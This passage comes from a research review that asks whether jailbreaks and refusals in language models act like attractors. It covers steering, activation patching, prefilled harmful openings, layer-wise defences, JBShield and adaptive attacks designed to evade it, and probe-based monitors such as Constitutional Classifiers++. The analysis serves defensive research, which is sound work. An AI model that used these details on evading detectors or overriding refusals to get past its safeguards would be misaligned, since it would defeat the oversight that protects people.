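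Evidence on convergence gives the escape version mixed support. Xu found that refusals lie unusually close together once the model has begun to write, but Son and colleagues compared two kinds of refusal and found them less alike than the matching answerable prompts. Finlayson and colleagues found a stable region for refusal, but nobody has shown that later layers return a displaced activation to it, so the recovery test remains open.

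The capture version makes the most demanding predictions and has the least support. Activations from different jailbreaks do not seem to converge in middle layers, and the jailbreaks' effects on the refusal and affirmation heads vary widely. No one appears to have run the capture test properly. This version could still hold for one family of attacks, such as nested fiction, whose activations resemble those of harmless prompts.

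### Suppression may be how a boundary is crossed

A defender of attractors can reply that these explanations describe different stages of one process. In this account, a suffix draws attention away from the request, certain heads then write less to the refusal direction, and the lower refusal score moves the activation across a basin boundary. In the cubic map, x could be the refusal score with its sign reversed. Suppressing refusal would then be the push, and the basins would determine what later layers do with the pushed activation.

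I think this reply correctly shows that evidence of suppression cannot refute the attractor account, but such evidence cannot support the account either. If suppression alone predicts whether the model refuses, the basin adds nothing to the explanation until someone finds an effect that depends on it.

One such effect would appear if researchers undid a push several layers after making it. If the cubic map starts at −0.3, adding 0.4 moves the state to 0.1, and five steps later it reaches 0.66. Subtracting 0.4 then leaves it at 0.26, and it still ends in compliance. In the additive model, the same subtraction returns the state to −0.3, and the outcome is refusal. In a real model, researchers could add a vector at an early layer and subtract it at a later one. If the model stayed jailbroken, the intervening layers must have done more than carry the push forward.

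Even that would not be enough to establish a basin, because plain amplification could produce the same result. The map that multiplies by 1.5 at every step turns 0.1 into 0.76 after five steps, and subtracting 0.4 leaves 0.36, which is still on the complying side. To tell the two apart, researchers would also have to run the recovery test on the jailbroken activation.

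## Does the attractor picture fit generation better than layers?

Attractors fit awkwardly with the layers of a single forward pass. They can be defined more naturally for generation, which is a feedback loop because the same network runs again with each new token added to its input.

The recovery and capture tests extend naturally to generation. If refusal is an attractor, a model should go back to refusing after a few compliant words interrupt its refusal. If compliance is an attractor, a model that has begun to comply should be hard to return to refusing.

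### A loop with an exit

A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, even as the text keeps growing. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) therefore treats the tokens that fit in this window as the state. There are finitely many states, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one, so generation is a Markov chain. The paper proves that this chain has a single stationary distribution, so if generation went on forever, the share of time spent in each state would not depend on the prompt.

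No basin is permanent when the software samples from all tokens, because the softmax gives every token some probability. A reply can always leave refusal or compliance, though it may stay there for a long time. Suppose a model has a refusing mode and a complying mode, and switches between them with a probability of 0.1% at each token. A reply that starts in the refusing mode has a 77% chance of being in that mode after 300 tokens, but after 5,000 tokens the starting mode makes almost no difference. These modes are metastable, and in a reply of ordinary length they would be practically equivalent to attractors.

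*Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a Markov chain, but assumes that refusal is absorbing, meaning that once a text contains the refusal token, it never leads to harmful content. Some jailbreaks observed by He and colleagues contradict this assumption, because the model opened with a refusal and then complied.

### The first few words

In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of its reply, which became known as shallow safety alignment (described in Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*). Later in the reply, the trained model predicts much the same tokens as the model it was trained from. Even a model without safety training can keep refusing if someone writes the first words of the refusal for it. So refusals seem to persist mostly because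 of ordinary text prediction, and safety training mainly determines how the reply starts.

Lyu and colleagues propose a reason why training changes so little after the opening. When a model learns to imitate an example refusal, the push on each correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If p is 0.1, the push is 0.9, and if p is 0.99, it is 0.01. The rest of a refusal is easy to predict from its opening, so most of the learning happens in the opening. Their theorem assumes that p is close to 1 later in the reply, but in two Llama models it was closer to 0.5. At p = 0.5, the push is still 0.5, so this effect alone probably can't explain why training changes the later tokens so little.

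Shallow alignment makes a refusal easy to override by starting the reply with harmful text. When *Any-Depth Alignment* started replies with 25 tokens of such text, refusal rates on one set of harmful requests fell from about 100% to below 10%. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that attacks succeed more often as this text gets longer. Training models to refuse partway through a reply helps, but Claude Sonnet 4, which is relatively robust, still refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

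The decisive tokens can come after the start of a response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request and then a decision before it answers. The trained model's predictions differ from the untrained model's throughout the assessment. The difference is largest near the decision and then fades.

Lyu and colleagues also ran what amounts to a recovery test for refusal, interrupting refusals with harmful text at random points. After a 25-token interruption, a Llama-2-7B model with ordinary refusal training continued with harmful content 77% of the time. The rate was 18% for a version trained to recover from harmful openings, and 3% for one trained to recover from interruptions anywhere in the reply. Ordinary refusal training therefore gives this model little tendency to return to refusing, but training it to recover can create one. The test is demanding, because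 an attractor only has to undo small disturbances and 25 tokens of harmful text is not a small one.

### Committing to a false answer

The closest causal test of attractors over tokens is about hallucination, not jailbreaks or refusal. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two correct and two hallucinated answers. For example, it sometimes completed a sentence about Myanmar's capital with Naypyidaw, the correct answer, and sometimes with Yangon. Comparing these completions holds the prompt constant, which jailbreak studies usually cannot do.

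Akarlar then patched activations between correct and hallucinated runs of the same prompt, at one layer and one generated token at a time. Each condition had 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts. Patching a vector from a hallucinated run into a correct run worked best at layer 20, where it caused hallucinations in 87.5% of trials. The reverse patch worked best at layer 24, where it corrected 33.3% of hallucinated runs. Sampling again without a patch gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time.

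In a separate experiment at layer 20, correction peaked at 29.2% when Akarlar patched the first generated token and fell to 12.5% by the third. Corruption worked about equally well at every step. Patching four tokens in a row raised the correction rate from 12.5% to 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is a stable basin that is easy to enter but requires sustained intervention to leave, which is the pattern the capture test is designed to detect.

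The evidence for sustained intervention is weak because the measurements are noisy. Three experiments included the same correction patch, at layer 20 and the first generated token:

| Experiment | Correction rate for the same patch |
|---|---|
| Varying the layer | 20.8% |
| Varying the token | 29.2% |
| Varying the number of tokens patched | 12.5% |

The success rate rose from 12.5% (3 of 24 trials) to 33.3% (8 of 24). If the trials were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 17% of the time.

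The asymmetry is harder to dismiss. Averaged over all 28 layers, corruption succeeded in 68.5% of trials and correction in 16.0%. But Akarlar reports no control for corruption, such as inserting a vector from an unrelated prompt into a correct run. A patch that merely disrupts a run may push it towards the model's usual kind of answer, and most of its answers to these prompts were not correct. So some of the asymmetry could reflect which answers are more common rather than how hard each state is to leave.

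In preliminary experiments, Akarlar also removed a direction associated with hallucination while the model was writing, and the signal returned within two or three steps. That looks like recovery, but the model could also have recomputed the signal from the false text it had already written.

### How a forced opening keeps its hold

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, ran similar experiments on refusal. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all 100 harmful requests when asked plainly, but only 3% when its reply began with a short affirmative phrase. Kwon computed the average difference between the activations of refusing and complying replies, then added it to complying replies to new requests. Adding it throughout the first half of the reply restored refusal in 74% of cases, while adding a random vector of the same length never did. Adding the difference at the first token alone restored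 refusal in only 13%.

The jailbreak seems to become harder to reverse soon after the reply begins. When Kwon added a harmfulness direction over the forced opening and roughly the first seven generated tokens, it restored refusal in 42% of cases. Adding it over the second half of the reply restored refusal in only 6%, even at double strength. We would expect this if an attractor had captured the activations, but the direction had almost no effect unless it was added at the tokens of the forced opening, so position may matter more than time.

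Kwon also blocked the reply's attention to the forced opening, which is close to the ideal version of the capture test, where the jailbreak text can no longer act as an outside input:

| Attention to the forced opening | Refusals | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3% | 51% |
| Blocked in the first half of the reply | 24% | 18% |
| Blocked in the second half | 4% | 53% |
| Blocked throughout | 29% | 3% |

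The harmful reply depends on the opening at first, but by the second half it continues without direct access to the opening. This is some of the best evidence that a jailbroken reply can sustain itself. However, the later tokens could still attend to earlier tokens in the reply, which already contained information from the opening.

The opening's influence doesn't appear to be specific to jailbreaks. In the base version of the model, which has no safety training, blocking early attention to the opening cut harmful content from 64% to 25%. Blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere had no effect. Kwon concludes that the opening works mainly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text consistently.

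Kwon describes a small "refusal attractor" in the safety-trained model. When the block made compliant words less likely, this model shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did. This shows a preference for certain words, but it does not show that different replies converge on refusal.

*Any-Depth Alignment* interrupted harmful replies midway by reinserting the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. Claude Sonnet 4 then refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. If compliance were a basin that deepened as the reply went on, we would expect refusal to become much harder to restore. But the inserted tokens may restart the model at the point where safety training taught it to refuse, rather than push it across a boundary.

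The same experiments help explain an apparent case of convergence. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) reports that activations for harmful and safe requests become almost indistinguishable after a forced affirmative opening, and that a probe trained on activations from before the opening does little better than chance on those after it. But *Any-Depth Alignment* trained probes on the reinserted template tokens, and these probes separated harmful from benign conversations with over 99.5% accuracy. The model can still recover the difference between harmful and safe requests from the rest of the grid, although it fades in the activations at the reply's tokens.

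### When a reply turns towards refusal

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, followed jailbroken replies token by token without changing the activations. At each step t they calculated a margin,

S(t) = (mean logit of compliance words) − (mean logit of refusal words)

using the ten highest-scoring tokens from each of two fixed lists. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multi-turn attacks, optimised suffixes and nested fiction, with 60 harmful requests for each combination.

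The margin usually turned negative early in failed jailbreaks, and late or never in successful ones. In one pair of attacks on Mistral with the same harmful question, it turned negative at the fifth token in the failed attack and at the 42nd in the successful one. The average margin over the first five tokens predicted success with an AUROC of 0.77.

The timing also depended on the combination of model and attack. With nested fiction, the shift that distinguished successful attacks came mainly before the first token in Gemma but mainly during the reply in Llama. Two attacks can therefore succeed equally often but take different paths, which fits poorly with a single route into a compliance basin.

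A positive margin at the end of the prompt does not mean that the model is about to comply. The average margin there was positive for every combination, including two in which only 5% of attacks succeeded. In 40% of failed jailbreaks, the margin favoured compliance at the end of the prompt but refusal on average during the reply, compared with 7.7% of successful ones. This change of sign need not mean that the model crossed a boundary from compliance back to refusal.

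Park and colleagues turned the crossing time into an early-stop rule. If the margin has not become negative within five tokens, the software halts the reply and substitutes a refusal. This reduced the attacks' overall success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%. It never halted replies to plain benign requests, but it did halt 46% of replies to benign requests written in the format of an attack. Adding a condition on the margin before the first token lowered that 46% to 12.6%.

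The absence of false alarms on plain requests is puzzling, because we wouldn't expect an ordinary helpful answer to turn towards refusal within five tokens. Perhaps the margin often becomes negative in ordinary prose for reasons unrelated to refusal. The rule also stopped none of the 41 successful multi-turn attacks, so the margin must have become negative within five tokens in all of them, and the model complied anyway. A negative margin therefore doesn't measure entry into a refusal basin that holds the reply.

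### Written reasoning as memory

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and this text can carry a state from one step to the next. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. When they kept the chain of thought from the original refusal, the steered model complied in 39% of cases. Removing the chain raised compliance to 70%, and letting the model write a new chain under steering raised it to 94%.

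The original chain therefore seems to keep the answer from changing under steering. The researchers do not report how often the model complies when it has no chain and is not steered, so some of the rise to 70% could come from removing the chain alone.

They then turned steering off and gave the model the chain it had written under steering. The model complied in 48% of cases. This is close to the test proposed earlier for layers, in which researchers undo a push and check whether its effect lasts. Here the chain carried the effect, because it was all that remained of the steering. The text is part of the state in a feedback loop, so this is a real form of persistence, but it does not require the activations to have an attractor of their own.

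Recovery from unsafe reasoning also depends on training. *Self-ReSET* (2026) measures how often a model gives a safe final answer after its reasoning has become unsafe, and raises this rate by training the model to recover.

In a study outside safety, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could recover while still being steered. They steered the models towards irrelevant topics as the models answered everyday questions. Llama-3.3-70B openly corrected itself and improved its answer in 3.8% of replies, and four smaller models did so in less than 1%. These figures exclude silent corrections, so the true rates may be higher.

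The off-topic text itself prompted some of this recovery, since even an unsteered model given an off-topic opening corrected itself 7–13.5% of the time. But earlier on-topic words did not fully explain why steered replies stayed on topic after a correction. Giving the steered model an on-topic opening of the same length instead improved quality less than half as much. Something besides the recent words seems to help the model resist steering, though these experiments do not show that it is an attractor.

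### A first switch and a lasting escape

A push can change what a model writes next without changing the kind of text it eventually produces. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* separates these effects by feeding GPT-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps, inserting text partway through, and grouping the results into clusters of similar texts. With about 40 inserted tokens, half of the runs ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run of the same prompt. But random sampling alone made two undisturbed runs end in different clusters about 35% of the time, and inserting text raised that rate by at most 32 percentage points.

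A run makes a lasting escape if it leaves its original cluster right after the insertion and is still outside it at the end. Lasting escapes were more common when the loop kept more text. When it kept only the last 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens produced a lasting escape in about 36% of runs. When it kept everything, 400 tokens produced one in about half of runs, and 1,500 tokens in 75–80%. Under a stricter measure, which requires a run to stay in the particular cluster it first moved to, the rate with the 12,000-character limit was only about 16%.

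Much of the persistence therefore seems to come from the inserted text staying in context. By Khona and Fiete's criteria, an attractor should hold without outside input, but these loops often return when the input is removed. None of the inserted texts were jailbreaks, but a long conversation also keeps its earlier turns in context. Researchers could test for capture in a multi-turn jailbreak by deleting the attacker's turns once the model has complied, then checking whether it still complies with a new harmful request.

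### Regions of prompts

The "attraction basins" in *Manifold of Failure* are high-scoring regions on a map of prompts. Munshi and colleagues describe them as places where diverse prompts "are drawn toward similar failure modes", but each prompt receives only one reply, so there is no feedback loop. The failures may also differ, because the score is the highest of ten scores for different kinds of harm. One prompt could produce fraud advice while its neighbour produces hate speech.

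The paper also argues that defences which rewrite prompts smoothly cannot remove these regions. Its main bound says that after such a defence, the harm score of an unsafe prompt x is at least

0.5 − L·K·dist(x, Z)

Here Z is the set of safe prompts, L limits how fast the harm score can change, and K limits how much the defence can stretch distances. The guarantee is weakest for prompts deepest inside an unsafe region. For one defence, a filter for improbable text, the researchers estimate L at 6.75 and K at 21.39. If they measured distance on their map, where cells are 0.04 wide, a prompt one cell away from safety is guaranteed a score of at least −5.3. Scores cannot fall below zero, so this bound holds whatever the defence does. The observed results varied widely between defences, with 76.5% of unsafe cells staying unsafe under that filter but only 27.3% when a model rewrote the prompts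 according to a set of principles.

A prompt is the starting state of the generation loop, so if harmful replies are an attractor, a region of successful prompts is a slice through its basin. The map can't show whether they are an attractor, because it records only the starting point and the final score and would look the same either way. Munshi and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work. Those would provide the missing dynamics, since each reply changes the state from which the next turn begins, and researchers could check whether conversations that start in different cells move closer together.

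## Would intervening in early layers stop jailbreaks?

If a jailbreak's effect grows from layer to layer, a small correction in an early layer could be as effective as a much larger one in a later layer. But not every account of jailbreaks predicts this growth, and early corrections also have problems.

### What a correction costs at each depth

Suppose a jailbreak leaves the earlier toy model at 0.1, just on the complying side. To restore refusal, a defence has to push the state below zero. In the cubic map, a push of just over 0.1 is enough at the start, but six layers later the state has reached 0.845, so the push must exceed that. The required push stays the same across layers in the additive model and in the escape version, where nothing pulls the state deeper into compliance.

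| Smallest push that restores refusal | At the start | After 2 layers | After 4 layers | After 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture (cubic map) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Escape (basin for refusal only) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Additive model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Plain amplification (each layer multiplies by 1.5) | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 1.14 |

If refusal has a basin, acting early has a second advantage because it leaves more layers for the state to settle into it. In the escape version, ending at −0.48 or lower after eight layers takes a push of 0.12 at the start or 0.32 after six layers. In the cubic map, the corresponding pushes are 0.12 and 1.07. In the additive model, the push is 0.58 at any layer.

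In the cubic map, intervening early allows a much smaller push only if the jailbreak starts close to the boundary. If it starts at 0.9, the required push grows only from 0.9 to 1. Plain amplification also makes the required push grow, so, as in the capture test, researchers have to measure the push relative to vector length, which can change quickly between layers. In a model with 2 billion parameters, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a length of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. A push of length 10 would be 13% of the vector at layer 22 and 5% at layer 24.

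Kumar and Ahuja's method often needed fewer patches in later layers, but the total push needed could still be larger there because patches can differ in size. For example, five patches of length 0.4 at right angles to one another add up to a push of length 0.89, while a single patch can have length 2.

### Why an early correction may fail

In the earliest layers, there may be little refusal signal to strengthen. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes an experiment that subtracted the refusal direction in Llama-3.2-1B. At layer 13, where this direction separated harmful from benign prompts perfectly, the model stopped refusing. At layer 0, where it separated them with 65% accuracy, the model's replies did not change. The subtracted vector was half as long as the refusal direction at each layer, so it may have been tiny at layer 0. The experiment also steered the model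 towards compliance, while a defence would have to steer it towards refusal.

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), removing an estimated refusal direction first had a substantial effect at layers 7 and 8. Some signal probably exists before that, since *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) reports that harmful prompts already align more closely with the refusal direction than benign ones do in early layers, and that the alignment grows with depth.

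Later layers may also undo a small correction. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that injected steering vectors shrank roughly exponentially along their own direction in later layers. This is a better test of recovery than most, because growth in vector length alone cannot produce such shrinking. However, the injected signal could have shifted into other directions instead of disappearing. The paper also uses the shrinking to explain why injections in late layers fail to affect the output. That explanation is puzzling, because an early injection passes through more layers that could shrink it.

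*Stories in Space* (2026) describes a similar result for a happiness direction. Steering at one layer faded within a few layers, while steering over a range of layers lasted to the output. In diffusion language models, *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) found that later layers corrected most of a push made at layer 6, except when the push was extreme. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) offers a possible reason for the exception. When researchers scaled up one layer's output, the next layer's correction grew at first but weakened beyond a scaling factor of about two.

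An early correction might therefore have to be large or repeated, which would remove much of its advantage. But none of these three studies pushed along a refusal direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's results suggest that models absorb pushes along meaningful directions less well than pushes along random directions.

Choosing which tokens to correct is also harder in early layers. Kumar and Ahuja's patches fell mostly on the user's tokens in layer 3, but more on the template tokens by layer 15. Harmful words can appear anywhere among the user's tokens, and an encoded request may contain none. An early defence has to find the relevant tokens or edit all of them, and editing all of them risks disrupting ordinary requests.

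### The activation-boundary defence

The main argument for intervening early is that attention has not yet carried the jailbreak's effects to other tokens. Wagle and colleagues found that attack prompts already suppressed many features at layer 0, while layers 2 to 4 stayed relatively stable. But an attack prompt contains different words from a plain request, so we would expect its layer 0 features to differ whether or not the attack works.

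In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) collected Vicuna-7B's last-token activations for 32,507 prompts, including 3,951 jailbreaks. In their two-dimensional plots, jailbreaks lay outside the cluster of harmful prompts from the low layers onward, and the shift looked largest in the low and middle layers.

Their larger sample also changed an earlier result. With 100 prompts of each type, as in a study by He and colleagues, a straight line separated harmful from benign prompts at layer 0, and most jailbreaks fell on the benign side. With 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign prompts, about half the jailbreaks fell with the harmful ones.

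Gao and colleagues then pushed the activations of refused prompts in random directions and found the distance at which refusals dropped fastest. This distance was larger in later layers, which they interpret as a safety boundary that is easier to cross in early layers. They did not divide the distance by the length of the activation vectors, so it could have grown only because the vectors did. In one example at layer 1, the model complied after a push of 30, refused after a push of 80 and complied again after a push of 100, which does not look like a single boundary. The experiment also measures how hard it is to stop the model from refusing, whereas a defence against jailbreaks has to make it refuse again.

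Their defence squeezes unusually large or small coordinates of the activation vector towards a typical value:

x′ = μ + α · tanh(β(x − μ))

Here x is one coordinate, and μ is the mean coordinate value at that layer, estimated from harmful requests. If α and β are both 1, a coordinate 0.1 away from μ barely moves, while a coordinate 3 away ends up 0.995 away. A search algorithm chose α, β, the layers and the share of coordinates to squeeze.

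After the squeeze, all the jailbreak activations lay inside a ball that covers 80% of harmful prompts, whereas less than 40% of them did before. But a strong enough squeeze would bring any activations together. The defence adds its own contraction to the network, so it could work whether or not the model has a refusal basin.

The search mainly chose layers 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B and layers 2 and 12 in Llama-2-7B. Both models have 32 layers. Gao and colleagues take this as confirmation that low and middle layers matter most. However, they started the search with layers 2 and 12 switched on and rewarded it for using few layers, so the layers chosen for Llama-2 are the ones it started with. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, counts six of the nine layers chosen in Vicuna-13B as early or intermediate, but those six include layers 26 and 29 of 40.

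The defence worked much better in Llama-2 than in Vicuna. These are the percentages of attacks that each model refused, without and with the defence:

| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 4 → 100 | 50 → 100 |
| AutoDAN personas | 6 → 44 | 98 → 100 |
| PAIR rewrites | 30 → 76 | 72 → 92 |
| DeepInception fiction | 10 → 58 | 74 → 100 |

The abstract gives an average of over 98%, which is about right for Llama-2, but the average for Vicuna in this table is 69.5%. In a larger test on Vicuna, the defence stopped only 21% of AutoDAN attacks. Any reply with a stock refusal phrase counts as a successful defence in these rates, even if the model goes on to comply.

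The defence did little harm to ordinary use, at least in Vicuna. The average quality rating rose from 3.28 to 3.33 out of 5, and replies took almost no extra time. Another defence, which has the model analyse the user's intention before replying, stopped every attack in the table but lowered the quality rating to 2.69 and nearly doubled the response time.

### The same correction at several depths

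*TERM* (2026) provides the best comparison of depths. Its defence detects jailbreaks at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and modifies the residual stream at that layer or a later one. Modifying layer 12, 16 or 24 stopped 94–99% of attacks, and the model refused 1.2–11.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Modifying layer 32, the last layer, stopped 96–100% of attacks, but the model refused over 96% of the harmless prompts. A likely reason is that no later layer can offset the change when a request is harmless.

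Detecting and correcting at layer 12 gave the fewest needless refusals while still stopping 99% of attacks. This is good evidence against waiting until the last layer, but it isn't evidence about layers before 12. Success rates were high at every depth tested, so there is little sign that jailbreaks become harder to reverse in later layers.

The best layer also varies with the model and with the tokens used to compute the direction. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that steering behaviours such as sycophancy worked best 35–52% of the way through Llama and Mistral models, but 63–70% of the way through Qwen2.5. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) selected layers to remove refusal from four reasoning models, and chose layers 15 to 17 for directions computed at the end of the prompt and layers 19 to 23 for directions computed from the chain of thought.

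Intervening early in a reply is different from intervening in early layers. Kwon restored refusal during the first half of a reply with an edit at layer 11, well past the earliest layers. The same method restored 69% of refusals in Phi-3-mini, compared with 2% for a random vector. In the original Qwen model, it raised refusals of benign requests with a forced affirmative opening from 12% to 18%.

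Developers can also train a model so that refusal does not depend on a single layer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* describes removing the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it.

### Steering with sparse features

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make corrections more selective. They ran harmful requests alone and inside jailbreaks, then used a sparse autoencoder to compare the features active at the request's own tokens. They used a statistical test to find the features that the jailbreaks consistently changed, and their defence shifts these back while the model runs. For a given setting, this amounts to adding one fixed vector to the activations, so it is ordinary steering with a more carefully chosen direction.

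They began at the middle layer of each model and tried only its immediate neighbours, except in Qwen, where an autoencoder was available for just one layer. Their results therefore don't show whether an earlier layer would have worked better.

The table gives safety scores out of 100 on twelve attacks, where a higher score means less harmful replies. The two steering columns use the strongest defence that lowered scores on tests of knowledge, instruction-following or fluency by no more than 10 points. "Plain steering" adds the average difference between activations on plain requests and on jailbreaks. The reminder is a written instruction to answer responsibly.

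| Model and steering layer | No defence | Sparse features | Plain steering | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 14 of 26 | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 20 of 42 | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 17 of 32 | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 19 of 28 | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 |

Sparse features worked better than plain steering in every model, though only slightly in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama, the written reminder did better than both and caused almost no loss of ability. Stronger steering raised safety to about 99 in all four models, but fluency fell to between 0 and 20 out of 100, and the safety measure counts nonsense as safe.

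At moderate strengths, the main drawback was that models followed instructions less well. This may be hard to avoid, because many jailbreaks work by getting the model to follow instructions. Compliance with benign requests fell more slowly on about 16,000 prompts designed to reveal over-refusal.

The 25 top-ranked features in Llama were all weaker at the request's tokens when the jailbreak was present, and 19 of them never fired there. This fits suppression better than the appearance of a new jailbroken state. Many of the features have labels unrelated to harm, such as drinks or musicians, so it is unclear what the jailbreaks suppressed. Some may respond to the request's position in the prompt.

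### Attackers who know the defence

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) computes one direction for harmful content and another for the difference between jailbreaks and plain harmful requests, using the layers where the groups differ most. If a prompt scores high on both, JBShield treats it as a jailbreak, strengthening the first direction and weakening the second. The paper's published examples of these directions come from layers 22 to 32, so good results do not seem to require early layers.

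Across five models and nine attacks, JBShield cut the average attack success rate from 61% to about 2%. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than 2%, partly because it changes activations only after detecting a jailbreak.

That test contains no harmless requests in jailbreak format, which are harder to classify. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of 850 AutoDAN prompts with benign content, the detector still flagged about 81% of them as jailbreaks in Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B, but only 3% in Llama-2-7B. In the first two models, the detector seems to respond largely to the format.

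JBShield edits the layers where jailbreaks stand out most, while *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) proposes skipping such layers. We can't determine which approach is right from how well a layer separates jailbreaks from other prompts.

In its creators' own tests, attacks designed to evade JBShield also had low average success rates, at 4% or less. Derya and Sunar (2026) built a stronger attack in *Revisiting JBShield*. On Llama-3-8B, it succeeded 46.2% of the time on average against the detector and up to 30.7% of the time against the correction. Low success rates for existing jailbreaks are therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop later ones.

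Derya and Sunar's own detector measures alignment with the refusal direction at several layers and tokens, giving 15 numbers per prompt. It flags combinations that are unusual for both harmless and plain harmful prompts. The best attack they designed against it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They suggest this is because the attacker must suppress refusal while keeping the combination of numbers normal. On these measures, their jailbreaks resembled neither ordinary refusals nor ordinary compliance. This fits poorly with the capture version, in which jailbreaks should end up near ordinary compliance.

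### Monitoring activations in deployed models

Detecting a jailbreak does not require knowing where to push the activations or how hard. A detector can also use information from later layers before blocking a reply. The Manifold Trajectory Kinetics detector, for example, did better with the later half of the layers than with the earlier half.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic built for Claude using a linear probe, which needs almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. In tests on about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4, the probe worked best when it read every layer, and attacks then succeeded about 1.4% of the time. The probe consistently did worse with fewer layers, so useful information seems to be spread through the network.

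In the full system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores each conversation as the model writes. If the score gets too high, a second model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Errors overlapped less between the probe and a text classifier than between two text classifiers, which helps explain why the combination works well.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic in a month-long shadow deployment. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second model, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. That rate is low, but the system targets only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it does not protect against jailbreaks in general.

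In about 198,000 attempts by human testers against the new system, one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions, and none did so for all eight. An older system had 13 such failures in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The new system may well be more robust, but there is stronger evidence that it makes fewer needless refusals and uses less computation.
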